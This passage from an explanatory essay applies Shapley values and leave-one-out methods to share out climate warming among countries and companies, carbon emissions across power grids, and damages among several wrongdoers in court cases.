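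The cost of a coalition is the warming that would have occurred between 1851 and 2022 if only its members had emitted. Wheatley calculated it with Hector, a simple climate model fast enough to run millions of times. Since nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions, he kept 256 configurations of the model that agree with observed warming and calculated the Shapley values for each one separately. The calculation took 154 hours on a 64-core machine. Wheatley has published the group memberships, the configurations and the resulting shares so others can check them.

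The table gives some of the results in thousandths of a degree. These results leave out carbon dioxide from cleared land. The last column is a median over the configurations, so it doesn't exactly match the two averages beside it.

| Player | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella Group (the United States and other large early emitters) | 280 | 271 | −3.3% |
| European Union | 119 | 116 | −2.7% |
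| BASIC | 111 | 110 | 0% |
| Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay | 39 | 34 | −11.1% |
| Arab States | 38 | 35 | −8% |
| Bolivarian Alliance | 18.1 | 15.6 | −14% |
| All 15 players | 762 | 739 | −3.2% |

Leave-one-out fails to allocate 23 thousandths of a degree, which equals the warming from about 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than most countries have ever emitted. One common fix is to raise every share by the same percentage. Wheatley reports that Li and colleagues did this in a study of fair national shares. Here, an increase of 3.1 percent would bring the Umbrella Group to 279 thousandths, almost exactly its Shapley value. The Bolivarian Alliance would rise only to 16.1, still 11 percent below its Shapley value.

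Scaling fails because the missing warming comes mostly from methane. Methane causes about 18 percent of the Umbrella Group's warming and 77 percent of the Bolivarian Alliance's. If the whole shortfall comes from methane, leave-one-out understates methane's part by about 18 percent for both groups. This is consistent with Wheatley's overall estimate of about 20 percent and with the 18 percent that the square root alone gave for small emitters.

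A reviewer of Wheatley's article objected that it didn't discuss how grouping countries affects the results. In Skåne, grouping the towns could have changed what each one paid. Grouping seems to matter little for shares of warming. In Hector's default configuration, the European Union's share is 116.8 thousandths when the other players are negotiating groups and 116.9 when most of them are single countries. Most of the warming comes from carbon dioxide, whose effect is roughly proportional to emissions, and a proportional effect gives the same shares however the players are grouped.

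### Ireland, New Zealand and Uruguay

Wheatley then took three countries with large methane emissions out of their groups and made each a separate player. The shares are again in thousandths of a degree:

| Country | Warming due to methane | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Difference | Shapley value with cleared land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 38% | 1.65 | 1.81 | −8.6% | 1.93 |
| New Zealand | 71% | 1.98 | 2.30 | −13.8% | 3.68 |
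| Uruguay | 78% | 1.15 | 1.34 | −14.0% | 1.93 |

New Zealand's share is uncertain by about 0.28 either way, almost as much as the 0.32 difference between the two methods. The difference is still better established than the share itself, because a more sensitive climate raises both methods' figures together. The percentage gap between them typically varies by only about one point across configurations.

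The emissions data are weaker for early years. Wheatley had no national methane figures before 1970 and estimated them from a global total and each country's share in 1970. These estimates have little effect on the results because most of that methane has since left the atmosphere. Changing New Zealand's early emissions by a quarter changes its contribution to present warming by less than 1 percent.

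Wheatley concludes that Ireland and New Zealand have exceeded any fair allowance of warming by somewhat more than earlier studies found, and that Brazil and Uruguay are closer to reaching theirs.

### Aerosols and cleared land

Some emissions cool the planet. Burning coal and ship fuel releases sulphur dioxide, which forms fine particles called aerosols that reflect sunlight. Their total cooling is large, perhaps 0.5 to 0.8 °C, but uncertain. Aviation and shipping have a share of about −10 thousandths, give or take 10, so they have probably cooled the planet slightly so far.

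Aerosols can also reverse the error in leave-one-out. In the default configuration, India would have caused 6.9 thousandths of a degree of warming alone, but removing it from today's world would lower warming by 9.7 thousandths. India's Shapley value is 8.1 thousandths, so leave-one-out overstates its share by 20 percent. This is probably because cooling also weakens with each extra tonne emitted. Aviation and shipping would cool the planet by 15.8 thousandths of a degree if nobody else emitted, but by only 9.3 thousandths when added last. Leave-one-out therefore gives a country that emits a lot of sulphur dioxide less credit for the cooling.

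Wheatley repeated the calculation using only the half of the configurations with weaker aerosol effects. BASIC's share rose from 111 to 132 and the unallocated part of the total rose to 3.9 percent, but the shares of Ireland, New Zealand and Uruguay hardly changed.

Counting cleared land makes a much bigger difference than the choice of sharing rule. Including the carbon dioxide released when forests become farmland raises the share of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from 39 to 92 and puts BASIC ahead of the European Union. New Zealand's share rises by 60 percent, compared with 16 percent from switching from leave-one-out to the Shapley value. Ireland's share barely changes, because most of its clearance happened before 1850, outside the period the accounts cover.

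### The world with and without one company

Leave-one-out is still by far the most common method. It is attractive for lawsuits because courts often ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and removing one emitter from a climate model answers a question of that form.

Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin used this approach in *Nature* in 2025 to estimate the harm done by fossil-fuel companies. According to Dartmouth's *Study Lays Out Scientific Path to Recouping Climate Costs*, extreme heat linked to 111 companies cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with $9 trillion of that linked to the five largest emitters. Borenstein (2025) describes the steps in *Saudi Aramco, Chevron, and 109 of the world’s biggest companies*. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations to compare global temperatures with and without a company's emissions, and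 found that Chevron, for example, had added 0.025 °C. They ran 80 more simulations to estimate the effect on the five hottest days of the year, then applied a formula that relates extreme heat to economic output.

The climate scientist Friederike Otto, who wasn't involved, told Borenstein that the methods were "quite robust". Another outside scientist, Michael Mann, thought the result was probably a vast underestimate because it leaves out so much. The estimate for the highest-emitting investor-owned company runs from $791 billion to $3.6 trillion, so the uncertainty is far larger than any correction of a few percent from using the Shapley value.

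Whether the charges to different companies add up matters when somebody bills many companies for the same damage or publishes a list of what each one caused. A court with a single defendant doesn't need to know. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) also removed one producer at a time. They traced 0.67 °C of the 1.30 °C of warming by 2023 to 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement, and found that each producer's contribution was enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate. These counts can't be added because the same heatwave can be counted for many producers. Courts face the same difficulty when contributors could replace one another.

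Company and country figures also overlap. Saudi Aramco tops Callahan and Mankin's list, with a little over $2 trillion in damage. In Wheatley's default configuration, Saudi Arabia's share is −3.7 thousandths of a degree, a slight cooling. The company figures include emissions from Aramco's oil wherever it is burned, while the national figures include only emissions from Saudi territory.

### Mankin's advice to Vermont

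Vermont had to choose a method for calculating companies' bills. After severe floods in 2023, the state passed a Climate Superfund Act to recover costs from companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2024. By the time the *Nature* study appeared, a lawsuit was challenging the state's authority to collect the money and its ability to calculate the amounts accurately.

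Mankin, in *Response to Request for Information*, suggested three ways to set what each company owes. Vermont could divide its total damage in proportion to emissions, so that a company with 1 percent of the world's fossil-fuel emissions over the period would owe 1 percent of the damage. It could run a separate leave-one-out simulation for each company. Or it could simulate the removal of various percentages of emissions, without naming companies, and publish a table in which each company could look up its own charge.

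For the emissions figures, he said Vermont could use public data, ask the companies, or start from public data and let the companies update them. The Carbon Majors Database covers 122 producers and estimates emissions from the fuel each one extracted, using annual reports and other filings. A second database, from Columbia University, covers only six large oil companies and uses their refinery output and sales instead. A company that refines much more oil than it extracts would presumably have a larger share in the second, so even published figures leave room for dispute about which company is responsible for which emissions.

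The proportional method may be the best of the three for this purpose, although it looks crude beside the simulations. Its shares add up by construction, and a company can check its bill with a calculator. It treats companies with different mixes of methane and carbon dioxide alike, which is a weakness, but the look-up table would do the same.

### When a simpler share is good enough

For carbon dioxide alone, proportional shares are good enough, because warming depends almost entirely on the total emitted. They can also work for methane if everyone emits at the same time. Region A in the example added 40 of the 58 units, or 69 percent, which is also its Shapley share to the nearest percent.

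When countries emit different gases at different times, Wheatley suggests averaging each player's leave-one-out and stand-alone figures. He presents this as a likely compromise between two negotiators. In the methane example, A would prefer stand-alone figures, which put it at 67 percent of the two regions' combined charges, and B would prefer leave-one-out, which puts A at 70 percent. With two players the average is exactly the Shapley value. With more it is an approximation, but usually a close one:

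| Player | Leave-one-out | Stand-alone | Average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 184.3 | 199.3 | 191.8 | 191.1 |
| Brazil | 22.5 | 29.5 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| India | 9.7 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

For 15 players, the average takes 31 runs of the model, while the exact calculation takes 32,767. The average's percentage errors are largest for players whose shares are close to zero, where such errors matter least.

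The shortcuts are riskier when harm starts at a threshold. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) divides a future overshoot among 14 causes of climate change, such as carbon dioxide, methane and volcanic activity, instead of among countries. The overshoot is the number of degrees of warming above 2 °C, added up over the years to 2100 in a scenario with very high emissions. All the causes together produced 141 degree-years, but their stand-alone effects added up to only 109, leaving 23 percent unexplained. Methane alone would presumably never reach the threshold, so its stand-alone effect would be zero, but its Shapley value is 17 degree-years because it adds to an overshoot that carbon dioxide has already begun.

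Jansma also showed that an approximation can be enough. Averaging over 50 orders of arrival, half of them reversals of the other half, took about 550 model runs instead of the 16,384 needed for an exact calculation. The largest error for any cause was typically about half a degree-year.

Leave-one-out can therefore charge too much or too little, depending on how the cost grows. Suppose that damage grows with the square of warming and two countries each cause one degree. The total damage is 4. Each country alone would have caused 1, but removing either would avoid 3, so leave-one-out charges a total of 6 for damage of 4. The Shapley value charges each country 2. The core is empty because neither country would accept a charge of more than 1, the damage it would have caused alone. For the cost of defending against AI, leave-one-out would likewise undercharge the companies if each additional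 capable model adds less to the bill than the one before, as with methane, and overcharge them if each adds more.

An approximation's errors also have to be fair to all countries. The shortfall from leave-one-out is concentrated on methane, so it consistently favours countries with many cattle or leaking gas wells, and they would have a reason to defend the method. If a shortfall of 3 percent were spread evenly over all countries, correcting it would hardly justify a week of computing.

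### Causing and owing

Wheatley describes his figures as shares of causation and says that assigning shares of responsibility requires further moral judgements. The two are the same only under certain views, such as strict liability, under which whoever causes harm must pay for it, whatever they knew or intended. The UNFCCC's phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" does not specify how those responsibilities differ.

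Li, Pelz and colleagues give examples of the extra judgements in *A principle-based framework to determine countries’ fair warming contributions*. They divide the warming the world can still allow under a limit such as 1.5 °C among countries by population, then subtract what each country has already caused. This combines equality with the principle that polluters pay. Some other versions give smaller allowances to countries that are richer or can borrow more cheaply, on the principle that those able to pay should do so. Others give smaller allowances to countries that have earned more from fossil fuels, on the principle that those who benefited should pay.

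They also vary the starting year, since a climate model can't determine which year is right. Counting from 1850 holds countries responsible for emissions whose effects hardly anyone understood at the time. Counting from 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment, avoids that problem but leaves out much of what the early industrial countries emitted.

Under the first version, with 1850 as the starting year and a limit of 1.5 °C, India still had 77 percent of its allowance in 2021, Brazil had 8 percent and China had just used up its own. South Korea had about half left in 1990 and none by 2006. Between 84 and 90 countries had exhausted their allowance by 2021, depending on the version. All the major developed countries were among them in every version, so the choice of principle mainly affects how much those countries owe.

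## An electricity network: calculating shares for many parties

Dividing warming exactly among 15 players took 32,767 runs of a climate model. An electricity grid can have thousands of generators and consumers, far too many for that approach. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley shares of a grid's carbon emissions for 1,951 parties in about three minutes, in *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems*. They assigned shares to consumers as well as power stations, reasoning that the stations run because of demand for electricity.

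### Solving the dispatch again for every coalition

Grid operators decide how much each generator produces by solving an optimisation problem called optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest set of outputs that meets demand, keeps every generator within its limits and overloads no line. To find a coalition's emissions, Feng and colleagues remove all other generators and consumers from the model, leave the lines in place and solve for the cheapest workable set of outputs. They then multiply each generator's output by its emissions per megawatt-hour (MWh) and add up the results.

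Here is an invented grid with four players. In one hour, a town needs 100 MWh. A wind farm can supply 40 MWh for free. A gas plant offers power at £30 per MWh and emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, but its line can carry only 50 MWh. A coal plant could supply the whole town at £40 per MWh and emits 1 tonne per MWh.

| Coalition | Cheapest workable dispatch (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Town | none | 0 |
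| Town, wind | wind 40 | 0 |
| Town, gas | gas 50 | 20 |
| Town, coal | coal 100 | 100 |
| Town, wind, gas | wind 40, gas 50 | 20 |
| Town, wind, coal | wind 40, coal 60 | 60 |
| Town, gas, coal | gas 50, coal 50 | 70 |
| All four | wind 40, gas 50, coal 10 | 30 |

The other seven coalitions don't include the town, so they have no customer and emit nothing.

Every row needs its own solution because the remaining generators change their output when one leaves. The gas plant emits 20 of the 30 tonnes, but removing it would raise emissions to 60 rather than cut them to 10, because the coal plant would make up the missing power.

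The Shapley value assigns 30 tonnes to the town and 20 to the coal plant, with credits of 6.7 tonnes for the gas plant and 13.3 for the wind farm. The gas plant earns a credit even though it emits, because it displaces coal whenever it arrives after the town and the coal plant. The core is empty because each player alone would emit nothing, while the four together emit 30 tonnes.

### How the work grows

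With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, which is 15 for four players and 1,048,575 for twenty. Each additional player doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more players. In Skåne, the 262,143 possible groupings of municipalities were too many to estimate a cost for each. The smallest network that Feng and colleagues tested has 26 parties and about 67 million coalitions. Dividing one hour's emissions exactly took 3,032 minutes, or about two days.

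A formula may make it unnecessary to list every coalition, so the Shapley value isn't always hard to calculate even with many coalitions. Illés (2022), in *Linearly representable games and pseudo-polynomial calculation of the Shapley value*, notes that the difficulty varies widely between games. Exact calculation is fast for airport games but NP-hard for weighted voting and for networks that connect users at the lowest total cost. A fast general method for either would also solve a large class of difficult problems that have no known fast method.

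Bankruptcy games show why Shapley values can be hard to calculate. In these games, a coalition of creditors can count on whatever is left after everyone else has received their full claim. Suppose four creditors claim 2, 4, 6 and 1 from an estate of 6. The Shapley value gives the creditor with the claim of 1 a share of 5/12. If the third claim were 8 and the estate 7, that creditor would receive 1/2. The shares differ because 2, 4 and 6 can be split into two groups with equal sums, while 2, 4 and 8 cannot. Yamazaki and Matsui (2025) proved in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* that in bankruptcies of this form, the smallest creditor gets less than 1/2 exactly when such a split exists. Deciding whether a long list of large numbers has an equal split is a classic hard problem, so calculating the creditor's share must be at least as hard.

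Runway and bankruptcy problems both take only about one number per player to describe, but the Shapley value can be much harder to calculate for a bankruptcy. The claims of a coalition's members add up, and different coalitions can produce an enormous number of different sums. The cost of a runway depends only on the coalition's largest member, so it is enough to sort the aircraft by the runway they need. The calculation is also always easy in the games Papadimitriou and Deng (1994) studied, where a coalition is worth the total weight of the links between its members, because the Shapley value splits each link's weight equally between the two players it connects.

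Even bankruptcy shares can be calculated in a reasonable time if the amounts are moderate whole numbers, because many coalitions then have the same total claim and a program can process them together. In Yamazaki and Matsui's method, the computation for each creditor grows with the size of the estate times the square of the number of creditors. A dispatch problem has no comparable shortcut, since a single transmission line at capacity can change what several generators produce.

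### Sampling the orders of arrival

The Shapley value is an average, so a sample can estimate it. A program draws an order of arrival at random, records each player's marginal cost, and repeats this many times. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give a sufficient number of orders:

number of orders = ln(2/δ) × r² ÷ (2ε²),

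where r is the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible marginal cost, ε is the error one will tolerate, and δ is the accepted risk of a larger error. If r is £1 million, an error of at most £10,000 with 95 percent probability takes 18,445 orders. Halving the error takes four times as many.

The formula does not depend on the number of players, but it requires knowing r in advance, and its guarantee is in pounds instead of percentages. If 2,000 players divide £1 million, the average share is £500, and a possible error of £10,000 makes the estimate useless. A percentage guarantee for every player is much harder to give, because the method would have to distinguish a share of zero from a tiny one. According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), even keeping each share within a fixed multiple of its true value is NP-hard in many settings.

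Estimating the shares in some games takes very large samples. One test in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (Illés and Kerényi, 2019) has 100 users in a ring around a central supply. Connecting a user directly to the supply costs 101, and connecting two neighbours costs 1. By symmetry, each user's share is 2. A user who arrives before both neighbours adds 101 to the total cost, and one who arrives between them usually adds 1. A user who arrives after both usually lowers the total by 99, because two links costing 1 each replace a direct connection costing 101. After 4 million random orders, the estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.04, or 2 percent of the share.

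Illés and Kerényi reduced this to 0.023 with the same computing effort by drawing orders in pairs. The best second order was close to the reverse of the first, as in Jansma's calculation for the climate overshoot. A user who arrives before both neighbours in one order arrives after both in the other, so the extreme costs mostly cancel. Pairing hardly helped in an airport game, where a player's marginal cost is nearly always the same, so there is little to cancel.

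Stratified sampling groups the draws by how many players arrived before the player whose share is being estimated. That player is equally likely to arrive at any position, so the program can estimate the average marginal cost at each position separately and take more draws at the positions where the cost varies most. Castro, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, found gains of around 30 percent on average and more than 80 percent in the best case.

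### Grouping similar households

If many players are alike, a coalition's cost depends only on how many of each type it contains. *Efficient Methods for Approximating the Shapley Value for Asset Sharing* (Cremers, Robu and colleagues, 2023) used this to calculate exact shares for communities of up to 200 British households with a common wind turbine and battery. With 180 small consumers and 20 large ones, a coalition can contain 0 to 180 small consumers and 0 to 20 large ones, so there are 181 × 21 = 3,801 combinations to cost instead of 2²⁰⁰. Each household remains a separate player, unlike the municipalities in Skåne.

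The saving is valuable because calculating each cost requires simulating a full year of demand, wind and battery use in 17,520 half-hour steps. But the saving shrinks quickly as the number of types grows. With 200 households of four types, split 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, there are about 1.3 million combinations.

Cremers and colleagues compared three approximations with the exact shares. The simplest was leave-one-out, scaled so that the charges covered the bill. The second calculated what a household would add to the cost of a group of each possible size, assuming the other members were all average households. The third used stratified sampling with 1,000 draws per household, adjusting the number of draws at each position as it ran.

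In communities of more than 100 households, all three methods came within 1 percent of the exact shares. In small communities, leave-one-out was off by about 5 percent for large consumers. The method with average households did at least as well as sampling in most tests, and for 100 households it needed a tenth of the computation. In a community with 90 percent small consumers, its error averaged 0.03 percent across community sizes, compared with 0.11 percent for sampling.

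Sampling also produces slightly different bills each time the program runs, and it may charge two identical households different amounts. Publishing the random draws would let a household check its bill, but identical households could still be charged different amounts. Because villagers have to trust the accounts, the repeatable method seems better even where it is slightly less accurate.

These results are encouraging for large groups of small, similar players, but we can infer less from them about a few large, very different ones. Cremers and colleagues had an exact benchmark only because they gave every household one of either two or four standard demand profiles, and real households vary more than that.

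### Predicting coalition results with a neural network

Feng and colleagues combined sampling with a second shortcut. Their sampling method, KernelSHAP, draws coalitions instead of complete orders. It then finds the shares that, added up over the members of each sampled coalition, come closest to the coalitions' emissions, while requiring all parties' shares to add up to the total. It draws very small and very large coalitions most often, in proportions that make the shares approach the Shapley value as the sample grows.

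Even so, the largest grid needed 100 million sampled coalitions for each hour, and each coalition required solving a new dispatch. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict a coalition's emissions from its members, the generators' prices and emission rates, the available wind and sun, and demand. They solved 10 million dispatches for each grid, using 7 million to train the neural network, 2 million to tune it and 1 million to test it.

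The table shows how many minutes it takes to divide one hour's emissions. A "bus" is a point where lines, generators or consumers connect to the grid.

| Test network | Parties | Exact | Sampling, with every dispatch solved | Sampling with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 30-bus | 26 | 3,032 | 723 | 0.08 |
| IEEE 39-bus | 31 | about 10⁵ | 799 | 0.09 |
| IEEE 57-bus | 49 | 10¹⁰ (estimate) | 857 | 0.11 |
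| IEEE 24-bus | 50 | 10¹¹ (estimate) | 1,416 | 0.16 |
| Central Illinois 200-bus | 157 | 10⁴³ (estimate) | 2,836 | 0.32 |
| IEEE 118-bus | 171 | 10⁴⁷ (estimate) | 4,114 | 0.33 |
| IEEE 300-bus | 260 | 10⁷⁴ (estimate) | 4,511 | 0.26 |
| South Carolina 500-bus | 290 | 10⁸³ (estimate) | 7,403 | 0.26 |
| Texas 2000-bus | 1,951 | 10⁵⁸⁰ (estimate) | about 10⁵ | 3.17 |

The last column leaves out the work of preparing the neural network, for which Feng and colleagues used a computing cluster. That work included solving 10 million dispatches, but dividing a year of Texas emissions hour by hour without the neural network would take 876 billion. The training assumed a fixed set of lines, so adding a line to the grid would presumably require a new neural network.

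Exact shares for comparison exist only for the 26-party network. There, the neural network's error was 0.64 percent for a single hour, compared with 0.15 percent for sampling that solves every dispatch. Over two weeks, the neural network's hourly errors partly cancelled, and its error fell to 0.17 percent.

For the larger grids, we have only upper limits on the error over many hours, 0.41 percent for the 171-party network and 2.22 percent for Texas. Feng and colleagues estimated these limits from a curve fitted to the sampling results and from the neural network's average errors in testing, so they deserve some caution. The percentages also apply to the whole list of shares, not to each share separately. If one party's share is 1,000 tonnes and another's is 10, an error of 2.22 percent in the list could amount to 22 tonnes, more than twice the smaller share. The limits are therefore too loose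 to assure a small consumer that its bill is accurate.

In the year-long Texas simulation, consumers were responsible for 164.7 percent of emissions and coal plants for 13.9 percent. Wind and solar earned a credit of 63.9 percent and gas plants a credit of 14.7 percent, which brought the total to 100 percent. Each group's share had the same sign as in the four-player example. Regions with plenty of wind and sun had negative totals even if they also had fossil-fuel plants, because their exports displaced emissions elsewhere.

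Three established methods of dividing a grid's emissions gave results that differed from the Shapley values by 45 to 97 percent. Two of the three assign emissions only to consumers by design, so much of the gap reflects a disagreement about who is responsible for emissions, which faster computing can't resolve. Feng and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the older methods fail to capture fairness.

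### When nobody can supply the costs

All of these shortcuts require a way to calculate the cost of any coalition they select. Engineers can do this for a power grid because they know its lines, generators and dispatch rules. They can work out what Texas would emit without its wind farms, even though that has never happened. The calculation assumes that the lines and the other generators' prices would stay the same, but a Texas without wind farms might have built more gas plants. The neural network learned from the dispatch model, so its estimates depend on the same assumptions.

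Faster calculation doesn't help without a trusted model of the costs, as with defending against AI misuse. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) examines the use of records of past costs instead. One example is a phone whose apps share the battery. The phone's records show which apps ran together and how much power they used, but not how much other combinations would have used.

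If costs add up, such records are enough to estimate each app's share to any desired accuracy. The estimates get worse as apps save more by sharing, for instance when two apps use one GPS reading. If an app's marginal cost never rises as more apps join and never falls below half its stand-alone cost, records of randomly chosen combinations determine the Shapley value to within a factor of about 0.71, and no method can guarantee better. Balkanski and colleagues proved that if an app's marginal cost can fall to zero, as a small aircraft's does once a larger one is using the runway, a reasonable number of records may fail to determine the shares to within any fixed factor, even with unlimited computing power.

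They also propose a different rule, the data-dependent Shapley value, which can always be estimated accurately from records. It meets four conditions modelled on Shapley's, but its shares depend on which combinations tend to occur. An app's share of the blame could therefore change if people began running it alongside different apps, even if every combination still used as much power as before.

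## Court damages: contributors who were each sufficient or each necessary

A court dividing damages among several wrongdoers cannot rerun the accident, but it can ask the "but for" question about every group of defendants, not just about each one alone. The answers form a cost function, in which a coalition's cost is the harm its members would have caused if everyone else had behaved properly. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) uses this idea to divide damages with cooperative game theory.

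### Injuries that follow one another

Suppose a driver knocks down a pedestrian and causes harm worth 40. An ambulance crew then drops the stretcher, which adds 30, and a surgeon treating the injuries from that drop makes a mistake that adds another 30. Without the driver none of this would have happened, so every coalition that lacks the driver costs nothing. The driver and the crew together cost 70. The driver and the surgeon together cost 40, because there would have been no operation if the crew hadn't dropped the stretcher.

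The core in its usual form is empty here, because the crew and the surgeon would each have caused nothing alone and so would accept no charge, while the driver would accept only 40. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, therefore reverse the usual condition, as game theorists do when players divide a gain, and require every group to pay at least the harm it would have caused alone. As a result, no group pays more than the harm its absence would have prevented. The driver then pays between 40 and 100, the crew between 0 and 60, and the surgeon between 0 and 30. This fits a rule that American courts apply to medical mistakes, under which a doctor who makes an injury worse is liable only for the extra harm, while whoever caused the original injury may be liable for all of it.

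The Shapley value lies within these limits. It splits each injury equally between the person who inflicted it and everyone whose earlier mistake led to it:

| Injury | Harm | Driver | Ambulance crew | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 40 | 40 | – | – |
| Fall | 30 | 15 | 15 | – |
| Operation | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 25 | 10 |

The calculation requires only the harm from each injury. Ferey and Dehez prove that only this rule divides the full damages from successive injuries while meeting two conditions. What people pay must not depend on harm done before their own mistake, and someone whose mistake did no immediate harm must pay the same as the next person in the sequence. If only the operation had done harm, the second condition would split its 30 equally, and the surgeon would pay 10. By the first condition, the surgeon still pays 10 however much harm the collision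 and the fall did. The same reasoning determines what the crew pays, and the driver pays the rest.

Other rules do worse here. Under the nucleolus, one party's charge can depend on what others did, as in the runway example. The surgeon pays 15, but would pay only 13.3 if the fall had caused harm of 10 instead of 30. The simpler of the two formulas considered for the Tennessee dams starts from leave-one-out charges, which are 100, 60 and 30. Together they exceed the damage by 90, so the formula takes 30 off each, and the surgeon pays nothing.

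### Either, both, or one against two

The "but for" test, the legal version of leave-one-out, fails when harm has more causes than were needed to produce it. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) examines such cases. In the standard example, two campers each carelessly leave a fire burning. The fires merge and destroy a lodge worth 100, which either fire would have destroyed alone. The lodge still burns if we remove one fire, so each camper owes 0 under leave-one-out. Courts have nevertheless held both people liable in such cases.

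Now suppose each fire was too small to destroy the lodge alone, but the two together could. Removing either fire would save the lodge, so leave-one-out charges each camper 100, which adds up to twice the damage. When either fire alone was enough, the charges added up to nothing. Interacting emissions produced milder versions of both errors.

Under the Shapley value, each camper pays 50 in both cases. The rule averages each camper's payment over the two orders in which they could arrive. The first to arrive pays the whole 100 if either fire was enough, and the last pays it if both were needed. Each camper is first in one order and last in the other.

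A third case has a stronger contributor. A bridge collapses under a weight of 16 units, and a train weighing 10 is about to cross it. A leaves a load of 6 on the bridge, and B and C leave loads of 3 each. A's load is enough to bring the bridge down under the train, and so are B's and C's together. With damage of 100, the charge in each order falls on the party whose load completes the fatal weight:

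| Order of arrival | Who pays 100 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

A pays in four of the six orders, and B and C pay in one each, so the Shapley shares are 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7. Under leave-one-out, all three pay nothing.

Many legal scholars would repair the "but for" test with the NESS test, which treats conduct as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. All three loads pass, because A's load forms one such set with the train, and B's and C's loads form another. But the test only sorts conduct into causes and non-causes. Ferey and Dehez recommend the Shapley value because it identifies the same contributors as the test and also measures how much each contributed.

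That measure depends on how the rest of the harm is divided. Ferey and Dehez quote an example from the legal scholar Michael Green, in which 100 units of asbestos are enough to cause a cancer and the victim was exposed to 105. If 21 companies supplied 5 units each, the Shapley value charges each a twenty-first of the damages. If one company supplied 100 units and another supplied 5, the small supplier pays nothing, because its asbestos makes no difference whether it is counted first or second. A company that supplied 5 units would find it hard to see why its share should depend so much on the number of other suppliers.

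### What equal shares hide

The Shapley value solves the problem of redundant causes, but it gives two wrongdoers the same shares whether either could have caused the harm alone or both were needed. Suppose the wrongdoers withdraw one after another, and each gets credit for the harm this prevents. Each one's credit equals the harm they would add if everyone arrived in the reverse order, so the average over all orders doesn't change. Saving the lodge from two large fires, each enough to burn it down, requires both campers to withdraw, while saving it from two small fires that burn it down only together requires just one. Counting harm prevented instead of harm caused therefore turns each case into the other, so any rule that gives the same shares under both counts must also give the same shares in both cases.

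In a case similar to the bridge, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where anything above 75 units is lethal. Firm 1 pours 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour 30 each. The salmon would have survived if only firm 1 had held back, but not if only firm 2 or only firm 3 had. The Shapley shares are again 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7. Leave-one-out charges firm 1 the full 100 and the others nothing, so here it at least identifies the only firm that could have saved the fish by itself.

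This difference matters to someone deciding whether to take care. Suppose putting out a small fire costs 60. Either camper could save a lodge worth 100 by putting out their own fire, but a camper who expects to pay 50 in damages has no financial reason to spend 60. If the fires are large and one camper puts theirs out for 40, that camper avoids paying 50 in damages, but the other fire still burns down the lodge.

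Economists disagree about how serious this problem is. According to *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, the Shapley value gives injurers optimal incentives because the victim always receives full compensation. Ferey and Dehez note, however, that the best incentives may require wrongdoers to pay more in total than the harm they caused. The first result probably depends on courts charging only people who fell short of the care expected of them. If a court expected one particular camper to put out a small fire, that camper alone would be at fault for letting it burn and would owe the full 100, and so would spend 60 to put it out.

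### Responsibility as the power to prevent

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, model events as a tree of decisions that records who acts when and what each person knows. They hold a group responsible for an outcome if the group could have prevented it and no smaller group within that group could have. A coalition scores 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise, and each person's share of responsibility is their Shapley value in the resulting game.

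If two people throw stones at a bottle at the same time, neither could have saved it just by not throwing, but together they could have. Each is therefore half responsible, even if one stone lands first. An influential theory by Halpern and Pearl would treat only the throw that landed first as a cause. Baier and colleagues reply that if two assassins shot someone simultaneously, we would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first.

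In their theory, responsibility also depends on what people knew. In one example, a prisoner dies if guard 3 fires a loaded gun, or if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it. Before anyone acts, guard 3 has two thirds of the responsibility and the others have a sixth each, as in the bridge example. Suppose guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 doesn't fire, and guard 3 knows this and fires. Guard 3 is then fully responsible, judged by what each guard could knowingly have prevented at that stage.

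In another example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows who has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has all the responsibility if it depends only on causation, but each marksman has a tenth if it depends on what they knew. A court would have to choose between these measures before calculating each marksman's share.

Baier and colleagues deliberately leave out intentions and values, so they avoid the word "blameworthiness". Courts have to consider them. If one camper forgot to check the embers and the other lit a fire in defiance of a ban, few people would want each to pay 50.

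### Weights for fault

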